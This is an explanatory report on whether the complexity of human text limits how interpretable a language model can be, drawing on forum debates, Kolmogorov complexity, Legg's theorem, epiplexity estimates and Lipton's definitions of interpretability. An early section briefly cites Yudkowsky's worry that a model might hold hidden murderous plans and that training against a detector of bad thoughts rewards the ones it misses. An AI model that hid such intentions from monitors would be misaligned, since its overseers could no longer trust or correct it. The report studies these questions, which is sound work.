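# Does the subject matter or the architecture limit how interpretable a model can be?

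## The claim and the debate it comes from

In machine learning, interpretability is how easily a person, using whatever tools are available, can work out correctly what a model computes. Large neural networks are hard to interpret. The engineers who build one can print every number inside it and still be unable to explain why a given input led to a given output. People disagree about the reason. Some blame the architecture, the form that engineers chose for the network, and expect a better one to give a readable model. Others blame the subject matter. A model that predicts human text well must contain a great deal about the world that the text describes, and since that world is complicated, they expect any such model to be hard to understand. Their position, which this report calls the floor claim, is that the complexity of what a model must encode sets a minimum on how hard it is to interpret,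 whatever its architecture.

If the floor claim is true and today's models are already close to the floor, searching for a more readable architecture is mostly wasted effort. If the claim is false, or if the floor is far below today's models, the field has settled on a needlessly opaque design.

### Language models, loss and weights

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over "France", "the" and thousands of less likely continuations. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to hold a conversation.

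Loss measures how well the model predicts. If a model gave probability *p* to the token that in fact came next, its surprise at that token is −log₂ *p* bits, and the loss is the average surprise over a text of *N* tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, and then the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 2ᴸ when the loss is in bits. Suppose two models read the same two tokens:

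- Model A gave them probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, so its loss is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 bits per token and its perplexity is 2² = 4.
- Model B gave them probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, so its loss is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2¹ = 2.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but even an ideal model would have some loss, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Loss is an average over the whole text, so knowing a rare fact barely lowers it. If knowing a fact reduces surprise by ten bits each time it comes up, but it comes up only once in a million tokens, the loss falls by 0.00001 bits per token.

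A model's architecture is its fixed form, meaning its parts and how they may connect. The GPT models use an architecture called the transformer, a stack of layers in which one kind of component moves information between positions in the text and another transforms the information at each position. Both kinds mostly multiply lists of numbers by matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Engineers decide how big the tables are and in what order the model applies them, but they do not choose the entries. The entries, called weights or parameters, start out random. The training program then runs the model on some text, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A programmer can write this procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, in a few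 pages, but in GPT-3 it sets 175 billion weights.

The number of weights is one obstacle to reading them (at one per second, GPT-3's would take about 5,500 years), but perhaps not the main one. A weight means nothing by itself. If the connection between two units has strength 0.034, one quantity contributes slightly to another, but what either quantity represents depends on all the weights that feed into it and on what the units behind those weights represent. A unit's position does not help either. If the internal units of a typical layer are shuffled and the matrices before and after them are reordered to match, the network computes exactly the same function, although the tables of weights look quite different. With *n* units there are *n*! such orderings, and training does not favour any one of them. Interpretability researchers therefore rarely read weights directly. They run the network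 on many inputs and look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation", and for circuits, which are the parts of the network that carry out a particular behaviour.

### From "inscrutable matrices" to a difficulty floor

The debate began with a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons for that view, he writes that we have no idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern systems. He argues that diagrams of where a transformer layer directs its attention don't help us tell whether the system was planning to kill us. He also doubts that better interpretability would be enough, because discovering that a system of middling strength has murderous plans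 does not teach anyone to build a strong system without them, and training against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses.

Later in the list, Yudkowsky separates two difficulties that the slogan combines. He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, both because its matrices are opaque and because their contents are probably too alien to translate into human concepts even if we could see them. Only the opacity is plainly a complaint about architecture, since alien contents might turn up in any powerful learner.

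Still, many readers concluded that the field should build AI out of something other than huge trained matrices. 1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, replies in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that a substantially more readable alternative probably does not exist, and gives three reasons.

One reason is that general intelligence may require connectionism, in which very many simple, uniform units are joined together. Intelligence evolved this way in separate lineages. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating, and then connectionist systems overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn acknowledges that this doesn't prove the point.

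The post compares the connectionist systems known to be possible and ranks matrix multiplication as the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire asynchronously, in bursts spread out over time, and just reading a connection strength in an analogue device or a living brain could take major effort. A digital network runs in synchronized steps, and anyone can copy it or stop it at any point. One commenter was not persuaded that asynchrony makes a network harder to interpret, arguing that nobody has tried with an asynchronous network that does anything impressive, because nobody can program one, and that the asynchrony might turn out to be a detail an analyst could abstract away.

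The most relevant reason here concerns the training domain, and 1a3orn thinks it would probably hold, though with less certainty, even if the other two were false. By 2023, researchers had already interpreted parts of neural networks. They had worked out the algorithms inside some small networks, found single neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving agent by changing one internal activation. (One of the maze researchers replied that the last result was a little oversold, because in many mazes the method could send the agent to only perhaps half of the locations.) So being made of matrices does not by itself make a network impossible to understand. Yet the great majority of GPT-4's weights remained unexplained. 1a3orn thinks it is obvious that no other machine-learning model would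 be simpler if it were trained on all human text until it reached GPT-4's perplexity.

1a3orn supports the claim by arguing that models form representations that suit their domain. An image network, for example, builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Language covers more than images do, because people write about things that exist, might exist or could not exist. A model that predicts the whole written record therefore has to represent something like an understanding of the entire world, and that will be hard to follow in any format. 1a3orn therefore predicts "with high confidence" that any machine-learning model that matches the perplexity of transformers will also be very hard to interpret at first.

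This prediction is easier to test than most in the debate, because someone could build the rival model and try to read it. The words "at first" weaken it, since they allow for any amount of later success. The argument also rests mainly on an appeal to what seems obvious. The image example shows that a network's contents depend on its subject, but not how much of the difficulty the subject accounts for. 1a3orn puts that share very high, writing that the inscrutability has "little-to-nothing" to do with deep learning.

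The replies to the post argued that this share was smaller. One commenter agreed that an easily readable alternative was unlikely but argued that the networks themselves are also hard to take apart, because of superposition (storing more features than a layer has dimensions) and other messy ways of representing information. Another argued that some possible model is almost certainly simpler than GPT-4 and predicts at least as well. Several wanted systems built from separate modules, with fixed connections and deliberate bottlenecks between them. 1a3orn agreed that this would help but doubted that it could be taken very far.

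The floor claim appears in a brief exchange in the same thread. One commenter blamed dense connections, because when every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, it is hard to verify that one activation does not affect another. The commenter suggested rounding the weights to three bits each and turning the whole network into a logic circuit, which might not be easier to read but would at least be "differently difficult". The next commenter thought simple changes to the training algorithm could help, and gave the choice of penalty on the weights as a hopeful example. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, makes all of them smaller, whereas an L1 penalty, on their absolute values, drives many of them to exactly zero and so removes connections. But the same commenter said that the "difficulty floor" depends on the complexity of the subject matter a model has to encode, which will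 be very high for natural language. An architecture that cannot support that much complexity will have a correspondingly high loss, even at its best setting of the weights.

This position is easier to defend than the one in the post. On this view, architecture and training method can contribute to the difficulty, perhaps a good deal, but can't reduce it below a certain level. The view leaves open where that level is and how far above it current models are, so someone could fully accept the floor claim and still think that most of what makes GPT-4 hard to interpret is avoidable.

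In the comments under the post, a critic pointed out that successful interpretability would turn a network into an ordinary high-level program, and that it is reasonable to wish people had written that program directly. 1a3orn answered that converting a finished model into another form is different from finding it in that form to begin with. Any network built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, has an exactly equivalent decision tree, usually an immense one. An algorithm that searched among decision trees might not find it in billions of years. The critic thought that people who understood the domain would search far more cleverly than that, as people did when they wrote chess programs by hand, though more slowly than gradient descent. An interpretable model may therefore be possible in the sense that a readable equivalent exists, even if no known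 training method can find it.

### Earlier and later versions

The idea that the complexity belongs to the world is older than the debate about matrices. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in their own understanding of the problem and made short-term gains, but general methods (search and learning) that used growing computing power eventually did better. Sutton's second lesson, which is quoted less often, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that space, objects, other agents and symmetries are all part of a complicated outside world, so designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and build in only the methods that let a system discover such things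 for itself.

Sutton's essay is about how to build a mind and does not discuss how to read one afterwards, but its view of the world's complexity qualifies the floor claim. If that complexity is "endless", as he puts it, no model captures all of it, and learning methods find good approximations. His more recent work with Khurram Javed develops this into a "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises as the view that the world is massively more complex than any agent. The floor for a particular model must therefore be the complexity of whatever it has to capture to reach a given loss, rather than the complexity of the world as a whole, and it presumably rises as the loss falls.

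The argument resumed in May 2025 with Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which focuses on the learning algorithm. Many people at MIRI and around it had hoped for a "glass box", an intelligent program short and clean enough for its programmers to understand completely. Wyeth suspects that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence can be written, but that it would do little for transparency because it would learn and modify itself until the result looked like noise. Transformers already have a fairly simple training algorithm that produces a complicated model. Wyeth draws partly on a theorem by Shane Legg about the size of powerful predictors and partly on the theory of data compression. A file that cannot be compressed any further has no regularities left, so it looks like random digits to an outside observer. If understanding is a kind of compression, a mind that understands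 a great deal should look much the same. Wyeth calls all this intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical support.

Three months later Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the question to the forum directly. He had come across a 2022 tweet by Yudkowsky about billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers, and asked what the alternative was supposed to have been. His example was the fact that tyres are usually black. If the programmers of an advanced AI write such facts into its source code, he argued, the code becomes unimaginably long and nobody can follow it, because there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and the black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. Otherwise, the code defines a learning algorithm that picks up the facts for itself. That algorithm may be perfectly legible, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was legible too.

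Byrnes then went through the tweet word by word, looking for the source of the objection. If the problem is that the numbers are in matrices, replacing them with a causal diagram of 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes would make the model no easier to understand. John Wentworth had already argued in 2022 that logical and probabilistic systems are no more interpretable than deep learning. If the problem is the number of parameters, cutting them to 175 million would hardly make the model readable. Cutting them to 175,000 might, but an average adult knows about 20,000 words, so the model would have fewer than nine parameters per word, even before it stored any facts about tyres.

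Some of those who answered agreed that inscrutability had been inevitable. One commenter observed that hand-written rules had lost to large sets of numerical parameters on nearly every task, and that anything that weighs a lot of numerical evidence and returns probabilities will resemble a big matrix. The more interesting replies came from people who accepted that there would be a great many learned facts and asked for some other kind of order. One compared the problem to computer security, where engineers get a trustworthy program by restricting how they write it, and struggle to prove anything about a program file from the internet. Another had hoped for a learning algorithm that stores its concepts in a known format, so that a researcher would know what sort of thing each entry was, even among a billion. A third would let the model of the world stay opaque provided that people could read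 the system's values, which might be far simpler. Others pointed out that the values would have to refer to things in the world, and so would be defined in terms of the same opaque model.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody in these exchanges wrote the argument out step by step. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. To reach low loss on a body of text, a model must encode the subject matter of that text, meaning the regularities and facts that make its tokens predictable.
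2. Any encoding of that subject matter has a minimum size, and for human text the minimum is very large.
3. Anything of that size is hard for a person to interpret.
4. A change of architecture can therefore remove only the difficulty above the minimum. An architecture too simple to hold the subject matter will give a model that is easier to read and has higher loss.

"Size" here means description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in full. "Added difficulty" is the difficulty above the minimum, which comes from how a network encodes its subject rather than from what the subject requires.

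A model that predicts text well without having captured what the text is about would be strong evidence against premise 1. It might rely on surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, and never represent the facts behind them. How much that would matter depends on how much of the loss such patterns can remove and how much only knowledge of the world can remove. Another kind of counterexample would be a model that keeps the facts outside its weights, in a library it consults as it reads. The subject matter would still be encoded, but in a form that people can already read.

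Premise 2 would fail if a short description generated most of what a model needs. The digits of π look patternless, but a few lines of code can produce any number of them. One participant in the 2025 discussion hoped that a system with a readable model of chemistry, and a readable method for moving between levels of description, might similarly work out that tyres are black without having stored that fact. To refute the premise, the derivation would also have to fit within the limited computation a language model has for each token.

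Examples of large things that people understand perfectly well would count against premise 3. Anyone can look something up in an encyclopaedia, for instance, even though no one can hold all of it in mind. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend the premise, or something near it, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They warn that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model succinctly enough for a person to grasp. But a complete account that short is a far more demanding goal than a correct answer to one question about the model, and size could rule out the complete account while leaving single questions easy to answer.

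Premise 4 mostly follows from the other three, but it also assumes that difficulty and size go down together. If a model could become easier to read by growing longer, as a program does when its author adds comments and spells out the variable names, the smallest encoding would not be the most readable, and the minimum in premise 2 would be the wrong place to look for a floor. Wyeth's remark that a fully compressed object looks like noise is another reason to doubt the assumption. The premise could be tested directly by training two architectures on the same text to the same loss and comparing how much work it takes to explain each. A large gap would prove that much of the difficulty in the worse one was added. It would not refute the floor claim, which is compatible with any amount of added difficulty, but each further gain in interpretability at equal loss would lower the upper bound on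 the floor. The claim would no longer matter in practice if such gains continued until a model as good as GPT-4 was easy to read.

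## How much a model must store to predict its subject

The first two premises are that a model with low loss must contain its subject matter, and that the subject matter of human text has no short description. Making them precise with information theory requires separating two things that make data long to describe: structure, the regularities a model can learn and use, and entropy, the unpredictability that remains however good the model is. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin a million times and a third of the tosses come up heads. The only thing worth learning is the bias, and writing down the number of heads takes about 20 bits. The order of the heads and tails takes roughly another 918,000 bits, and no model can reduce that, because one toss does not help to predict the next. The 20 bits are structure and the rest is entropy. The floor claim concerns structure, which a long list of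 random passwords almost entirely lacks despite its high entropy.

### The two-part bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low K because a one-line loop can print it. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits. Fewer than one string in a million can therefore be shortened by more than 20 bits.

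Any predictive model offers a way to write a program for *x*. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into a code in which a token of probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, exactly the model's surprise at it. The code for a whole text is then as long as the model's total loss on the text (the loss per token times the number of tokens), give or take a couple of bits. Anyone who has the model and the code can decode the first token, feed it to the model, decode the second, and so on to the end. The model M and the code together are therefore a complete description of *x* in two parts, and they cannot be shorter than the shortest description there is:

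K(M) + (total loss of M on *x*) + c ≥ K(*x*)

Here c is a small allowance for the decoding routine and for stating how long the text is. Moving the loss to the other side gives a minimum size for the model:

K(M) ≥ K(*x*) − (total loss of M on *x*) − c

*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* gives the same inequality for a simpler kind of model, a finite set that contains the data. K(M) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model's probabilities, so it covers both the architecture and the weights, compressed as far as possible. The derivation doesn't depend on layers, matrices or gradient descent, so it applies equally to a transformer, a decision tree and a handwritten program.

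Each extra bit of total loss lowers the bound by one bit. The minimum in premise 2 is therefore a curve over loss, so how large a model of English must be depends on how well it has to predict. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed studying such curves in 1973. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* develops their theory, which relates each permitted model size to the best achievable fit to the data.

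The zero-loss end of the curve is a poor guide to what a model should learn. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that the data can serve as its own model, which gives an optimal two-part description with nothing left to encode. Such a model is too specific because it includes the random peculiarities of the data. For the coin, it would store all 918,000 bits of heads and tails, which would not help predict the next toss. A language model has to predict text it has not seen, so the floor claim depends on the part of the curve near the loss that a good model reaches on new text.

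### A million facts

The bound gives definite numbers when the data are simple enough. For example, a text might list the birthplaces of a million invented people, each birthplace drawn independently from 16 equally likely towns. Each fact takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the list takes 4 million bits, and by the counting argument almost no such list has a noticeably shorter description. A model that recalls every fact has zero loss and must therefore hold 4 million bits, whatever its architecture.

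A model that holds only 2 million bits must have a total loss of at least 2 million bits, or an average of at least 2 bits per fact. It might store half of the birthplaces and guess blindly at the others, losing nothing on the first half and 4 bits on each birthplace in the second. Or it might narrow each person's birthplace down to four towns and lose 2 bits on each. A better design can waste less space, but it can't bring the average loss below 2 bits.

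This supports a weak form of premise 1. Whatever brings a model's total loss below K(*x*) must be somewhere in the model. But the model need not represent people, towns or births, since a lookup table would do just as well. The 4 million bits also don't have to be in the weights if the model can access the list while it runs.

For real text, premise 1 also depends on how far surface patterns can lower the loss. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages, and he took the results to suggest that predictability stops improving after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeats the measurement with language models instead of people. In many texts, the number of bits per character keeps falling as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters, and the models learn this long-range structure only gradually during training.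 *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) also finds predictive structure in long documents, at length scales spanning many orders of magnitude.

A model therefore has more to learn than local word habits. But a dependency across several pages may not require knowledge of the world. For example, an unusual surname that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and a model can use this pattern to improve its predictions. These measurements show how far apart related parts of a text can be, but they do not show how much of the improvement depends on knowledge of what the text is about.

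The example also shows where premise 2 could fail. Its facts are independent by construction. If a simple rule determined every second person's birthplace from the previous person's, the list would need only 2 million bits plus the rule. Real facts have many such connections, and no one knows how much finding them all would shrink the total.

### Legg's theorem

Wyeth's argument that a powerful learner ends up opaque relies partly on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg. Legg's paper, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is about infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one, with no limit on time or memory. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity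 of at least *n*, to within a constant.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. If the predictor guesses 0, the next symbol is 1. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns the sequence. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a few lines that flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and a predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have complexity greater than *n*. Legg also constructs a predictor that succeeds up to *n* and is only slightly larger than *n* bits, so this lower bound is nearly exact.

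Legg proved that a program must be complex itself if it is to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity, including sequences built to defeat it. One participant in the 2025 forum discussion took this to mean that a program can predict complex sequences only by being that complex itself, but Legg's paper contains a counterexample. A random string of a billion bits, repeated forever, is a very complex sequence because any program that generates it must contain those bits. Yet a tiny predictor that looks for repetition will learn the sequence after making mistakes on the first pass. Human text is one source of data, and nobody constructed it to defeat a particular program.

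Legg's hard sequences are also very remote from anything people could write, so his theorem gives no minimum size for a model of English. He shows that a single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence whose first *n* symbols some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large *n*. When *n* is 300, 2ⁿ already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the sequences that require a large predictor take even longer to compute. The fixed-size predictor is useless in practice, because it runs every program of up to *n* bits for an exponential number of steps. Legg notes that limiting the time needed to generate the sequence makes the problem trivial unless the predictor's resources are also limited. He suggests restricting both and also asking how quickly a predictor learns, which he expects to be a much harder analysis.

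### Why computing time has to count

The two-part bound applies to English, but using it requires a value for K(*x*), and no program can compute K in general. The combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor gives an upper limit on K(*x*), since together they are one description of *x*, but a shorter description might always exist.

A lower limit is even harder to establish. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any formal system of mathematics has a constant L such that the system contains no proof that a particular string has a complexity above L. The argument resembles Legg's. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and print that string. If L is large, this program is much shorter than L bits, since it needs only the rules of the system and the number L. It would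 therefore print a string that, according to the proof, no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical formal machines, whereas the most advanced AI models have encoded terabytes. So nobody will ever prove that a particular body of text, such as the English Wikipedia, has a Kolmogorov complexity of even a million bits. The birthplace example avoids this problem only because it assumes that the facts are random and draws a conclusion about nearly all such lists, rather than about any particular one. Chaitin's theorem means that nobody will ever prove premise 2 when it is stated in terms of K, but the theorem does not suggest that human text is simple.

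Another drawback of K here is that it ignores how long a program takes to run. The first billion digits of π have a very low K, but a language model does too little computation per token to run the short program that generates them. For digits far along in the expansion, it must either have stored them, at about 3.3 bits each, or treat them as random and predict them no better than chance. Cryptographers rely on an extreme version of this. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small secret key into a long string, so its output has a tiny K. Cryptographers believe that no reasonably fast algorithm can tell the output of a good generator from coin tosses, which would mean that no feasible model can predict it better than chance.

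Ignoring computing time also makes structure hard to separate from entropy. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves that the curve of best fit against model size is flat for every string that shares little information with the halting sequence, an uncomputable list of which programs eventually stop. Text that people write presumably falls into this class. With no limit on computing, a nearly trivial model of such text then gives a total description about as short as a rich model does, because the leftover code can encode the structure that the model omits. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need restrictions. To be meaningful for models that people can run, the floor claim has to be about the structure that a learner with limited computing time can find.

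### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues define such a measure and call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Take some data X and a limit T on computing time. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within the limit, choose the program P that makes the two-part description shortest:

minimise |P| + (expected total loss of P on X)

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, and its loss is the time-bounded entropy. Random bits have almost no epiplexity, since "every string is equally likely" is a very short program and no longer one predicts better. An endlessly repeating pattern has little of either quantity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so on this measure it counts as noise, as it should for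 any observer without the key.

The researchers also tested whether a short rule for producing data implies a small model for predicting it. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules fits in a single byte. They trained transformers to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress and predicted no better than chance. With rule 54, the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the networks learned a large amount of structure. The three generating programs are almost identical, so the length of the program behind the data is a bad guide to how much a time-limited model has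 to store.

A predictor may even need more machinery than the process that made the data. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and write the clues to fit, but a reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. In a controlled version, the researchers gave a transformer sequences of symbols drawn according to a table of probabilities and hid part of the table. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the symbols it had already seen, although the program that generated the sequences contains no estimation procedure. Networks also learned more structure when part of the table was hidden than when they saw all of it or none of it.

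However, one result shows that the size of the smallest adequate model depends on how much the model computes and whether it can work in steps, both of which a designer controls. The researchers trained transformers to predict rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks gave the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, apparently by learning a growing catalogue of moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly.

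This case is the most favourable for someone who hopes that a system could work out the colour of tyres from a readable theory of chemistry, but Finzi and colleagues think it is unusual. They expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data, unless the computing budget is extraordinary. They write that programs far simpler than today's models might predict such data by simulating the laws of physics, but would probably need more computation than any physical observer could perform. This is a judgement they have not proved, though it is hard to see how anyone would run such a simulation for each token of a novel.

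How much a model must store also depends on what it has to predict, even when the subject stays the same. The researchers trained transformers on a large collection of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which can be found by applying the moves in order. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the players might have reached it. Networks trained on the second format had higher loss but learned more structure, except at small training budgets, where the networks probably learned only surface statistics common to both formats. After further training, the networks from the second format were also clearly better at judging which side had the better position, and about equal at solving chess puzzles. A model with higher loss can therefore have learned more structure, and losses are comparable only between models that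 predict the same data in the same form.

### Estimating the structure in text

Searching over all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss curve lies above the final loss. Suppose a network reads five batches of 1,000 tokens each, and its loss on each batch, measured just before it trains on that batch, is 10, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. The excess over the final loss is 6, 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate of what the network has learned is 9,000 bits. The estimate is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

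This works because two people with identical untrained networks could use them to send the data. The sender encodes each batch with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in the same way. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network, and the total length of the encoded batches is exactly the sum of the losses. Subtracting the length of the data when encoded with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone. Finzi and colleagues admit that the subtraction isn't rigorous. Both quantities are upper limits on the true values, so their difference could be higher or lower than the true difference.

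Their stricter method avoids the subtraction. It trains a teacher network on real data and a student network on text that the teacher generates. The sender describes that text to a receiver who already has the student. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so the description needs only enough bits to cover the difference between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. *Requential Coding* (2026) explains that the receiver can then repeat the student's training exactly without having the teacher, which makes the description an explicit code for the student. The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

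Using the stricter method, the researchers compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, with networks of up to 160 million weights. Structure was a tiny fraction of the information in all three. The text had the most structure, followed by the chess. The pictures had the most information overall but the least structure, because more than 99 per cent of that information was unpredictable pixel detail.

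For larger datasets they used published scaling laws, which are formulas for the loss of a network with *N* weights after training on *D* tokens:

loss = E + (N₀/*N*)^α + (D₀/*D*)^β

E is the loss that no amount of data or size removes, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. When computing power is no longer the bottleneck, the loss-curve method gives the structure in a dataset of *D* tokens as

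S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × *D*^(1−β)

The constants that Finzi and colleagues list give the following values for a trillion tokens, converted from nats to bits.

| Data | Structure (billions of bits) | Irreducible loss E (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2.4 |
| Images, 32×32, as learned visual codes | 14 | 4.8 |
| Video, as learned visual codes | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Images, 32×32, as raw pixels | 5 | 3.3 |

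Tokens of different kinds are not equivalent, so the comparison between rows is rough. Still, the text contains more than six times as much structure as the richest image data here, which fits 1a3orn's remark that language covers more than images do. Ninety billion bits is about 11 gigabytes, or 0.09 bits for each token of text. That is far less than the 1,120 billion bits that a large model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up.

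The same formulas give a rough estimate of how the structure varies with loss. With a very large network trained on a trillion tokens, the loss is about 0.23 bits per token above E. Allowing twice that excess would reduce the structure from 90 billion bits to about 16 billion. Each halving of the excess multiplies the structure by about 5.7, so models that predict slightly worse could be much smaller. Ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure, so the complexity of English is not a fixed quantity.

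These figures support premise 2 as a practical claim, but they do not establish the minimum a model must store. They come from the looser method, which tends to overestimate. More importantly, they describe what transformers store when trained in the usual way. Epiplexity is defined over all programs, and a different architecture might reach the same loss with a shorter program. Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture as a source of error and believe its effect is usually minor, but they did not measure it. The theory does not establish that minimum either. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data with high epiplexity exist, but the proof guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, far more slowly than these estimates do.

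The loss-curve method also shows which kind of model needs the 90 billion bits. Consider a program that starts with random weights and keeps training as it reads the trillion tokens. By the definition of the estimate, its average loss over the whole text is only 0.09 bits per token higher than the finished network's. Yet the program contains only an architecture and a training procedure, and fits in a few pages. Like the small predictor that learns Legg's repeating string, it makes mistakes early on, while it is still learning. The two-part bound therefore allows a very short program to predict all of this text well. The bound requires a large store only for a model that must predict well from the first token, as a finished language model does. By the last token, the short program has built up such a store in its own weights.

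## What it means for a model to be interpretable

According to premise 3, anything as large as a good model of human text is hard for a person to interpret. Whether that is true depends on what the person has to achieve, because size limits the four abilities described below to very different degrees. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean, and he concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three of them concern how a model works: whether a person can hold the whole model in mind, read each of its parts, or understand the algorithm that trained it. Many people who ask for interpretability instead want to get a correct answer to a particular question about the model with a reasonable amount of effort.

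### Four senses of the word

Lipton's strictest standard, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is so limited that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its weights for each token, so working out a single prediction by hand would take thousands of years. In this sense, premise 3 is true of GPT-3.

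The same standard also rules out some models known for their clarity. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. But he also notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed to make a prediction with it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A balanced tree with a million end points is far too big to remember, yet a person can follow any one prediction through about 20 questions. Researchers still use Lipton's categories. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

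There is little evidence that people prefer shorter models among those small enough to hold in mind. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) reports nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that a program had learned from data in four domains. It found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. However, the study measured plausibility, meaning how readily someone accepts a rule as an explanation. The paper defines comprehensibility separately, by how few mistakes a person makes when applying the model to new cases. An extra condition may make a rule more convincing without making it easier to apply.

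A model can be understood part by part, which Lipton calls decomposability, if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A larger model has more parts, but each part need not be harder to understand, and a team can divide the work. A part is harder to understand when its meaning depends on other parts. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Someone who reads only that weight could easily draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

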